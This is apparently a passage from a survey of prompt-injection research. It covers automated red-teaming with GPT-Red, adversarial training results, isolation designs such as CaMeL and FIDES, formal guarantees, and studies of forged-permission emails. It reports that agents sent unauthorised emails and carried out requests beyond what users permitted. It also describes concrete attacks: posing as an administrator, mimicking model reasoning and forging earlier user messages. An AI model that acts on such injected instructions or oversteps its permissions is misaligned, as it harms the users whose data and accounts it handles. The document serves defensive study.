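Each scenario has a threat model, which defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red might control one search result, the body of an email, a banner on a web page or a few unimportant files. It cannot rewrite the search tool or the user's instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and often receives the probabilities of the defender's tokens, which again show when an attack almost worked. OpenAI made most of the scenarios from ordinary training tasks by letting the attacker control one such piece of text, so it can make more kinds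 of scenarios as it trains its models on more kinds of work.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, many attacks written for one failed against the other eight.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, point out that training an attacker and a defender together is difficult because several properties of both models have to improve together. Wallace and colleagues report that their joint training was stable. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a tactic, and recovered when the attacker found another.

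OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of a 2025 competition, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for the human testers. Part of the gap comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, a general model, did about as well as the humans when it could not query the defender and much better when it could, though still worse than GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

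GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an agent that talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Results of the training

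OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors to train several earlier models. The clearest gain was against an attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Ye and colleagues independently found the same weakness, which fits their finding that models judge where text came from by its style.

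GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts in scenarios held out from training. Indirect injections, the kind the email assistant faces, still succeeded in just under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts in OpenAI's copy of the competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern in results that OpenAI published in August, where attacks that arrived through tools succeeded more often.

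OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well several models resisted a fixed set of known attacks that arrive through search results and other tools. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of them, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, resisted 94.6%, so the most capable model was not the most resistant.

A model that does less is easier to protect, so OpenAI also tested general capabilities and whether the model refused legitimate requests. OpenAI says normal capabilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures. Figures would be useful because Guo and colleagues measured small losses on GPT-5-Mini.

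OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training for its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted, averaged over GPT-Red's attempts, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which reduced successful attacks by a factor of about 18. For direct injections, the share reached 99.99%.

Google and Anthropic also use adversarial training. Google reported in May 2025 that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on injections from automated attackers. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had rewarded Claude during training for recognising and refusing injections planted in simulated web pages.

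### Robust to one attacker or to all

A model trained against GPT-Red may have learned to resist only GPT-Red, not attackers in general. Training lowers the loss on the attacks that GPT-Red finds, but the attack with the highest loss may be one it missed. Wallace and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work. They write that sets of attacks from human testers, prompted language models or real incidents are limited in size, so models can quickly overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

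Guo and colleagues tested for the problem directly by hardening GPT-5-Mini, freezing it, and training a new attacker against it with reinforcement learning. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. Adding a second model to check the answers slowed the climb but did not stop it. The hardened model's score had also risen from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, an outside test.

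The developers' main reply is that the searcher is now much broader. GPT-Red trained against many defenders in scenarios that cover browsing, email, coding and images, so a model can't succeed by learning how one opponent behaves. Wallace and colleagues also kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training to test whether its resistance carried over to material it hadn't seen. They trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset in each area and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that it also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition.

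These results show that the training carries over to some new attacks and settings, but they are weaker evidence about new attackers. The competition attacks were a static test written before GPT-5.6 existed, and the other held-out tests used GPT-Red's attacks or scenarios. OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's output. GPT-Red could still adjust each attack to GPT-5.6's responses, but it had not been trained to exploit the new model's weaknesses. The held-out scores are also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose especially strong attacks and some marking errors keep any model below 100%.

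A better test would train a new attacker against the finished model, as Guo and colleagues did. For jailbreaks, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers kept out of training, and the model still improved on its predecessors. OpenAI's internal figures for injections come from GPT-Red's own evaluations. On attacks collected by an outside company, Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

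In the longer term, OpenAI plans to keep repeating the cycle. Each new attacker trains against a more robust model, and the attacks it finds help train the next model. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages. They plan to extend its training in both areas.

The company has more computing power than most attackers, and it can see model reasoning that they can't. But attackers benefit from better models too. GPT-5.5 had no special training as an attacker, yet it found working attacks in more scenarios than the human testers once it could query its target. An attacker who can get a comparable model to do this, and can practise on a private account, no longer has to search for attacks by hand.

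## The view that the system must be restricted instead

Training makes the model less likely to follow malicious instructions in a stranger's email. Many security engineers assume that some attack will eventually succeed, and try to build the assistant so that it can do little harm when that happens. They limit the tools, data and addresses the assistant can reach, as they would for any program that might contain a serious bug.

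Willison calls the most dangerous combination of features the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. He argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable way to prevent data theft through prompt injection, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. An email assistant restricted this way could not send mail or show images from arbitrary websites, because an image's address can carry stolen data to the server that hosts it.

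Such limits have to be exact. Salesforce let its AI agent's interface load images only from listed domains, but one listed domain's registration had expired. Researchers registered it and showed that an injection could send data about sales leads to their server.

An assistant that can't send anything is also much less useful. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend limiting the tasks an agent can perform, and the practical question is how useful an agent can remain under such limits.

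### A model for a single task

One option is to give up generality. A language model first learns to continue text, and only a later stage, called instruction tuning, teaches it to follow instructions. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, skipped that stage and built a separate model for each task:

1. They collected harmless inputs, such as product reviews to summarise, or had GPT-4 make some up.
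2. They had an ordinary model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, perform the task on each input.
3. They trained a base model, which had no instruction tuning, to produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

The finished Jatmo model receives only the data, because training has built the instruction into it. It computes *g*(*x*) from the data *x*, whereas an ordinary application computes *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*) from an instruction *s* and the data. On seven tasks, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models, which lost little quality.

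Stronger attacks succeeded more often against models trained in this way. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) trained three small models to summarise reviews and attacked them with a program that recombines and varies its prompts. Between 10% and 25% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 100% against a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the same data. The model that wrote the best summaries of the three was also the easiest to hijack. Suri and McCrae suggest that the base models had learned some tendency to follow instructions from the tutorials and forum posts in their original training text.

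Jatmo therefore doesn't guarantee what the model will write. But if the model has no tools, a successful attacker can only make it write a bad summary. The larger drawback is that every instruction needs its own model. This is practical for a shop that repeatedly summarises reviews, but not for an assistant whose user types a new request each time.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping a general model but never showing it untrusted text. The privileged model has the tools and sees the user's request. The quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the five latest messages, the system works like this:

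1. The privileged model requests the messages. The controller fetches them, stores them under the name VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, again without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

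The stranger's order to forward password resets reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search or send anything. That model can still write a false summary, perhaps one that persuades the user to paste private data into a website. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, awkward to use, and loses its protection if a single programming mistake exposes the privileged model to untrusted text.

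Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out the steps the user wanted, but sends the document to the wrong person.

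### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a user who asks the system to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. Before the system reads any email, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address.

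A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its origin. The email comes from outside, so both it and the address extracted from it are untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow mail to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others. If the user asks only for a summary, the plan contains no step that sends mail, and the stranger's email cannot add one.

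*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee more precisely. A plan may contain branches, such as "if the email mentions a meeting, open the calendar". Untrusted text can influence which branch the program takes, but it can't create a new one. The paper reports that earlier tests on AgentDojo found CaMeL much more secure than several simpler defences, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark, but that prompt injection is not fully solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies and users have to answer the requests for approval.

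### FIDES

CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, so it is awkward for jobs where the assistant must see one result before choosing the next step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model choose each tool call in turn and controls what the model has seen when it chooses.

Every piece of data carries two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and anything made from untrusted data is untrusted too. The other lists who may read it. For data made from *x* and *y*,

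readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary code can enforce two rules:

- An action with consequences goes ahead only if the model chose it without seeing untrusted data.
- A message goes out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

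The second rule would prevent the assistant from sending password resets to a stranger even if the stranger's email had fooled the model.

If one hostile email entered the conversation, the first rule would block every later action with consequences. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, as in the two-model pattern, and leaves trusted results visible. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

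1. The model fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in variables.
2. The model asks a quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request. The system forces the answer to be "true" or "false".
3. The model reads the answer. If it is "true", the model has the quarantined model put the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The model calls the calendar tool with that variable.

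The developer has to let the system make a decision based on one untrusted bit. A stranger can exploit that bit to put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't specify a search for password resets with a single "true".

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, though without the forced answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks needed. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off and never with them on, after the researchers corrected some of the benchmark's verdicts by hand. The researchers used one fixed attack and labelled a field untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Someone protecting a real mailbox would have no list of the attacks and would have to work out which fields a stranger can write to.

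### Only narrow types cross the boundary

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built complete agents around answers too restricted to contain an instruction, such as a forced "true" or "false". Their quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote, but not free text.

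One of their assistants arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined agent reads the other person's replies and returns only a list of time slots, each chosen from a fixed set. The privileged agent compares these with the user's calendar and picks a time or makes another proposal. A separate model, which never sees the replies, writes the next email.

Numbers need limits too, because a long enough number can encode a sentence. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short for this reason, and their shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10.

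Their third agent repairs software. The quarantined agent reads a bug report from a stranger and returns the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers. A planner that sees only these values proposes three repairs. A judge that has read the report returns the number of the best one, and the privileged agent makes that repair.

| Agent | Tasks completed: ordinary | Tasks completed: protected | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: protected |
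|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents ran on GPT-4o and the third on GPT-5.2. Protection reduced the repair agent's successes by about a third, because bug reports often contain explanations that a category and some line numbers can't express. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a suitable set of values for that agent. Narrow types don't stop attackers from deceiving agents. An attacker can still use a bug report to point the repair agent to the wrong file, or use fake reviews to raise a product's score.

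### The fence theorem

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for agents that, like CaMeL, fix a plan before they read untrusted text. A test cannot provide such a proof, even if no attack succeeds.

The first difficulty is defining security. A classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depend on the user's private data. That would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, even though the user wants those times shared. Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

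Suppose an agent runs twice with different private data, σ₁ and σ₂, and the attacker sends the same text both times but receives different messages. The agent has then leaked the difference between σ₁ and σ₂. It is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every such difference, even if the attacker must send it a different text.

For example, suppose a stranger injects an order to send the user's free times. The reference agent would send them in reply to a genuine meeting request, so the stranger gains nothing by injecting the order. But if the agent obeys an injected order to add a password-reset code, it fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

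This definition has a gap. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a secret number is right. Its answers can then distinguish any two numbers, one guess at a time, so the definition allows an injection that reveals the whole number. Dongol adds a stricter version, in which the text sent to the reference agent can't depend on the secret.

The main theorem concerns a fence. A monitor, which is ordinary code, checks every tool call. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and it never gives them back. Dongol proves that any plan is then relatively secure, and the proof also establishes the stricter version. The argument is short:

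1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to obey.
2. After it, the monitor silently refuses every injected call, which changes nothing the attacker can see.
3. The monitor treats the planned calls exactly as it does in the reference agent, so the attacker receives the same messages from both.

The restrictions must be in place before the agent first reads untrusted input. If the agent loses its sending tool only after reading a stranger's email and then a secret, the model can send the secret before the tool is removed.

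Dongol produced the formal proofs with help from Anthropic's Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle verified all of them. They still depend on several conditions:

- Each injection makes the model issue one tool call. If it can run a whole program, the program also needs a sandbox that discards whatever it writes.
- The times at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. They can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's refusals.
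- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.
- For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model can't go on obeying injections forever.

The software around the model must also meet seven assumptions. For instance, every tool call must go through the monitor, the attacker must not be able to see refusals, and strangers must not be able to write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders therefore does not count as a trusted source.

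The theorem covers only leaks. It doesn't cover an injection that deletes emails without revealing anything, although a fence that withdraws the delete tool would block the deletion. Dongol also excludes systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The largest exclusion is agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, which is how most ordinary agents work, including the email assistant. Because these agents have no fixed plan, there is no reference agent to compare them with.

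Dongol also examined 25 small example agents. One used the two-model pattern without tags, and its quarantined model could copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sent out. CaMeL-style tags prevented this whatever the quarantined model did, but they also blocked the honest reply. In another example, the plan sent the attacker "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages were public constants and passed the tag check, but the choice between them revealed something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol did not model it.

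### Why an attacker's choice of input matters less

An attacker can search for a filter's rare mistakes, but a guarantee like Dongol's holds for every text the attacker could send. Let *L*(*S*, *x*) be 1 if text *x* makes system *S* do something that the guarantee forbids, and 0 otherwise. The guarantee means that

max over *x* of *L*(*S*, *x*) = 0

The attacker then gains no advantage from moving second, making a million attempts, using a better attacking model, or having a copy of the source code.

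The monitor only has to record that an email came from outside, which ordinary code can do. It doesn't have to determine what the email would make the model do, so the proofs about undecidable filtering don't rule it out. Like a conservative filter, it treats every stranger's email as possibly hostile, but the user still gets a summary of it.

Attackers can still look for cases that the guarantee doesn't cover. Peters-Gill and colleagues found one in a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its planner, but it pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

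Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, the guarantee fails in any such hierarchy of agents if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They repair the design by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the repair. Despite its 0.2% rate, the second system had a flaw that attackers could target.

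The interpreter and the policies can have flaws too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some Python features make information flow hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. Willison worries more about the requests for approval, because people who see many of them learn to click "yes". He points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged.

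### What isolation costs

Restricting the sending tool also stops the assistant from answering an email it has just read. This isn't a fault under relative security, because the reference agent is under the same restriction. Even a monitor that refuses every call meets that standard, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

The user can restore some of what the restriction removes by approving replies. Dongol shows that approving the tool is not enough, because an injected call can use up the approval before the planned reply does. If the user approves the exact recipient and text, the attacker receives only the approved reply, though its timing may still reveal something. But the assistant is less useful if the user has to check every reply.

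Isolation is hardest to reconcile with tasks whose next step depends on what the untrusted text says. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final reply would work whatever the data contained, as long as the model can refer to the data by name. "Summarise my last three emails and send the summary to Ann" is data-independent. "Do the jobs on my to-do list" is not. They classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand and measured how many an agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

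| Area | Data-dependent tasks | Completed by ordinary agent | Completed by FIDES with its rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Defenders of isolation can cite the first column of figures, which shows that only about a fifth of all the tasks are data-dependent, and only one in twenty in the area closest to the email assistant. Some of these tasks can still go ahead if a true-or-false value or a choice from a short list is enough to select the next step.

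Much of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, which better models can avoid. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found in October 2026 that the loss from their design tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest ones.

Better models can't remove all of these failures, however, because FIDES caused many of the banking failures by design. In these cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked the payment because the instruction to pay came from untrusted text.

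The figure of one in twenty also depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers wrote. No comparable count seems to exist for what people ask of their own assistants. A user who wants five emails summarised loses little from isolation, but if the request is to deal with whatever has arrived, the assistant has to decide what to do next based on the emails' contents.

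## Can a general agent tell a legitimate instruction from an injected one?

An assistant that handles a user's email must decide which of the requests in it to carry out. Some researchers treat an injection as an instruction hidden in data, and want to teach models to follow only the user's instructions and treat all other text as data. Others reply that a useful assistant often should do what an email asks, and that the same sentence can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user has allowed.

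### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. Its opening example has no attacker. A user wanted a summary of some emails, and in one of them Daniel asked the user to send back a confirmation. The model sent the confirmation itself, despite instructions not to act on requests in emails.

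Let *g*(*s*, *d*) be the model's output for an instruction *s* and data *d*. The researchers add a probe *x*, which is a short extra task, to one or the other. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where *D* measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and E is the average over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. If it makes no difference to the model where the probe is, the score is 0.

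Nobody can compare all possible outputs, so each probe in the researchers' test set, SEP, has a one-word answer that would otherwise be unlikely to appear. In one test, the model judges the mood of a text that also contains a question about what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and ignores 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 60/80, or 75%, and its utility score is 80%.

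Without special measures, nine models had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but lowered their utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3% without this loss. But GPT-4 had generated much of the test data, which may have helped it.

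More recent training has separated instructions from data with less loss of usefulness. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports roughly a fivefold improvement on SEP. After training, models carried out 11.8 to 13.9% of the probes in the data. They still gave substantive responses more than 94% of the time, so the improvement did not come from refusing requests.

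### Building the separation into the model

Ye and colleagues explain why a real boundary between sources of text would be better than training on known attacks. A model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will also treat the user's own upload request that way. A model that reliably identified where text came from could ignore an upload request on a web page and still carry out one from the user.

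One way to give a model this information is to change how it represents words. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which is normally the same whoever wrote the token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the list by 90 degrees if the token is data, so that each pair (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The researchers trained several models this way on ordinary instructions, with no attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models trained with markers alone. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

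Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and restrict how much untrusted text can influence the model. The application labels each token as coming from the developer, the model itself, the user (or another trusted source), or an untrusted source. The labels then enter into attention, the step in which a model works out how much each earlier token should affect the current one. For a current token *i* and an earlier token *j* with labels *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the attention score is

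*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and *B* is a number learned for each pair of labels. Training starts with *B* strongly negative wherever the model's or the user's tokens would draw on untrusted ones. Influence depends exponentially on the score, so lowering a token's score by 10 divides its influence relative to other tokens by about 22,000. An attacker can change *k*ⱼ by choosing different words, but cannot change the label.

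At most 0.05% of attacks succeeded against any of four small and mid-sized models in each of three sets unlike those used in training. Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks on one model, Llama-3-8B, using full access to its weights. These succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time, compared with 50.71% and 48.44% against the undefended model.

These are among the best results for any change to the model itself, but they depend on the labels. In the attack examples they built for training, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the injected sentence untrusted and treated the text around it as trusted. In a real application, emails arrive without the injected sentence marked, so the whole email would have to be labelled untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the legitimate content too, which makes the method a poor fit for an assistant that summarises strangers'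 email. They suggest finer labels, or milder suppression combined with a detector. But a detector would bring back the need to judge the content, which the labels were meant to remove.

Pant and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee protection, though they exempt models with hard barriers inside attention. But such a barrier blocks a colleague's reasonable request along with a stranger's orders.

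### Instructions that the user wants followed

The *ASIDE* experiments assume that an email client should always treat the contents of emails as data. This assumption suits summarizing emails but not many other tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem, and notes that a more nuanced policy has to find the instructions in the data and then decide which to follow.

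In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan as it goes, so a defence can do well there by ignoring all third-party instructions. On the new tasks, filters such as PIGuard mistook so many helpful instructions for attacks that agents completed almost nothing. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, also lost much of its usefulness. Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

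Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open, which is how *AutoDojo* sorts its tasks. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user asked the agent to do whatever the content said than when the user named the action, even if the content still supplied the details.

A fixed rule about sources isn't enough to tell legitimate instructions from injected ones. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that checks text for injections, has a rule that if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email are not injections. This lets the agent follow Alice's instructions, but also those of anyone who has broken into her account. A rule to ignore all instructions from Alice would block the intruder, but it would also stop the agent from helping her.

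In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore make the definition depend on context. They count an indirect injection only if the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's goal. For example, a recipe blog has no authority over an agent, but an agent asked to find a recipe and order the ingredients should still buy what the recipe lists. To apply the definition, a defence must work out which text caused an action and what the user's goal was. Siu and colleagues model this knowledge with idealised "oracle functions", which real defences can only approximate.

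### Contextual integrity

Sahar Abdelnabi, who helped develop the separation score in 2024, now sees limits to separating instructions from data. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this separation is justified for simple uses but holds back more autonomous agents. They propose judging an agent's actions by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of the setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. For example, a doctor may share a patient's test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

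The theory describes each flow by five parameters, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these to actions. The table applies them to two emails the assistant might receive.

| Parameter | Stranger's email | Colleague's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender: who is asking? | Someone unknown to the user | A member of the user's team |
| Receiver: who gets the result? | An outside address | The same colleague |
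| Subject: whose data or interests are involved? | The user's | The company's |
| Information type: what is the request for? | Password-reset emails | The latest sales figures |
| Transmission principle: on what authority? | None, since the user asked only for a summary | The user told the assistant to answer the team's questions about sales |

Both emails contain an instruction, so a rule against following instructions in data would treat them alike. The parameters show why the assistant should refuse one and carry out the other, and they also describe what an attacker has to fake. If a stranger passes for a member of the team, the request for sales figures looks the same as it does in the right-hand column. An attacker can also try to persuade the agent, without faking any of the parameters, that an action is justified, for example because the user will lose a client if nobody replies.

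### Emails that claim permission

To test defences against such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of almost identical business emails. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, for instance under a company policy, while the other merely mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Neither used the wording typical of injections.

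They gave all 8,400 emails to two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen email with a false claim than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detectors got 0.43 and 0.59.

The result shows that these two detectors can't identify false claims of permission, which is unsurprising because they look for a different kind of text. A detector trained to flag every claim of permission would also flag the true ones, because the email alone doesn't show what the user has permitted.

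In the next experiment, the models also received the user's request. Each model had a tool for sending email and instructions to use it when appropriate. In half the cases, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the model should not have sent any email. In the other half, the user asked it to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary only: neutral email | Summary only: false claim | Reply requested: either email |
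|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97–98% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | almost 100% |

SecAlign-70B, the hardened version of the same Llama model, did worse than the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training suppressed responses to the wording of typical injections, or that it was designed for a simpler situation in which a model should never act on an outside request. The false claims themselves added only three or four percentage points. Both models failed mostly because they did not treat a request for a summary as a limit on what they could do.

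Another side effect of SecAlign's training was that the model flagged fewer injections when asked to. On 4,300 conventional injections written by people, neither the Llama model nor SecAlign sent any email. But when the user also asked for a warning about suspicious content, the Llama model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

### A persistent attacker

Newer models did much better on the prepared emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used a second copy of Claude as an attacker to revise the emails. After each attempt, a judge explained whether the target had read the claimed permission as the user's words or as a stranger's assertion, and the attacker tried again. The attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios.

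The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4%. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user that seemed to grant permission. In one case, the target's written reasoning shows that it dismissed the original claim as something the sender asserted, but treated the forged message as something the user had "explicitly stated". The best emails also worked unchanged on other models. They succeeded 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable, followed by 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

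Attacks that relied on persuasion alone rarely worked on Claude. Their success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but this figure is unreliable because the attacker often broke the rule against inventing permission.

The 96.7% is also limited as a measure of serious harm, because an attack counted as a success if the assistant sent any email at all, and the prepared emails mostly asked for routine confirmations. Sending one still violates the user's instructions, but an order to forward password resets would probably have worked less often. The attacker also had the assistant's system prompt. The tests did not include GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

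### Mistakes without an attacker

Two further experiments involved no deception. In the first, a user let an assistant handle one kind of request from a certain person, who later asked for something outside that permission. Without earlier exchanges, three models carried out 29.9 to 36.2% of these unauthorized requests. After the person had made one to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models still carried out more than nine in ten of the requests the user had allowed.

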